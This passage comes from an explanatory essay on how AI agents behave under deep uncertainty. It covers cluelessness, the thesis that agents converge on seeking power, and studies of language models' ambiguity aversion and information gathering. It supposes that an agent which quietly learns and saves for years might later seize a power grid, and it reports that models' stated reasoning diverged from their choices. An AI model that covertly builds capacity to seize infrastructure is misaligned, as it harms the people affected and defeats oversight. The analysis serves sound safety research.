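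Such an agent would have little reason to change its environment, because everything seems to go as predicted. In the paper, a human manager can restart exploration by adding a new business model to the agent's list, though a manager who is making good profits may not want to. The paper assumes that only people can be aware that they are overlooking something. That assumption seems doubtful, since designers could give an agent a budget for trying things it doesn't expect to work. The paper also notes that companies run entirely by people have the same problem.

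### When consequences are too uncertain to compare

An agent with vast goals may be unable to tell whether even a simple action will help. Philosophers call this *cluelessness*. Suppose a power station would be worth 10 to an agent this year, compared with doing nothing, but its expected effects over the next million years could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000. The total might be anywhere from −990 to 1,010. Under a permissive rule like Bradley and Steele's, the agent is allowed either to build the power station or to do nothing.

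If agents were clueless about every choice, they would have no more reason to gather resources than to rest, so we could no longer expect them to converge on seeking power. That wouldn't make them safe, because seizing power would still be permissible.

The forum post *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* reverses this argument. It argues that learning and other ways of building capacity are so plainly useful that cluelessness can't be complete. The best candidates, such as studying, resting when tired and staying alive, have a *low footprint*, meaning that they have little direct effect on the agent's surroundings.

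The post quotes a counterargument from Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series on cluelessness. Someone who spends an evening thinking about a possible project may change which ideas come to mind later, and end up attempting something worse. The post replies that learning can go wrong for an agent with any goal, yet it seems to help in many fields. People also usually stay similar enough after learning something to use it for the same ends.

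This reply is convincing when an agent can check the results. A farmer who studies the river can see whether the harvests improve, but nobody can check the effects of an action over a million years. The post also discusses whether an ambitious paperclip maximizer would be clueless too. If it cared about every paperclip that will ever exist, it would probably face the same problem as a person who cares about everyone who will ever live. Cluelessness would then be worst for the agents whose vast goals cause the most concern, and would hardly affect an agent that only had to deliver lunches this week.

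The defense of capacity building also covers only part of the convergence thesis. It supports learning, saving and staying operational better than it supports seizing a power grid, which would affect many people in ways the agent can't predict. Still, an agent that quietly learns and saves for years may later be able to seize the grid, and by then it may be less clueless about the results.

### How language-model agents respond to ambiguity

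No published experiment seems to test directly whether AI agents switch from prediction to control when they don't know the probabilities. Related experiments examine whether agents prefer known odds and how well they gather information.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice like the one in Ellsberg's urn. One gamble had a known 50% chance of winning and the other an unknown chance, with the expected values matched. They focused on a small open Qwen3 model with about four billion parameters. When it knew the odds, it nearly always chose the gamble with the higher expected value. When one gamble's odds were unknown, it strongly preferred the one with known odds, as a maxmin agent would. Telling the model to feel sad made it slightly more averse to unknown odds, but altering its internal activations to try to make it sad made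 it less averse. Larger models might not share the preference for known odds.

Preferring known odds is different from acting to improve one's knowledge. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Battleship in which a captain can either fire or ask a partner about the hidden ships. Many of the models struggled to ask informative questions compared with 42 human players. A method for choosing better questions raised the information expected from an answer by up to 0.227 bits, where an answer equally likely to be yes or no carries 1 bit.

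Models may also fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognize that they need it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could identify ambiguous questions when asked to, but otherwise almost always answered without asking what the person meant. The ambiguity was in the wording, which a person can clear up in a sentence, so the result is weak evidence of how models would handle a market that nobody understands.

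In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), five models had to find their way through a grid with unreliable observations and spreading hazards. They generally gathered information early and moved on once they had a partial map, but some gathered far more than others. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that agents fail to balance the value of exploring against its downsides, even in simple settings and after training. It addresses this by giving them estimates of the relevant probabilities, which an agent under deep uncertainty wouldn't have.

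Artificial agents' stated intentions to explore can also be a poor guide to their behavior. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) scored how strongly models expressed an intention to explore in their written reasoning and compared these scores with the experiments the models then chose. On two of three measures, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero, and the models mostly stayed close to options they had already tried. When they could use a tool that estimated each option's uncertainty, their stated intentions began to match their choices.
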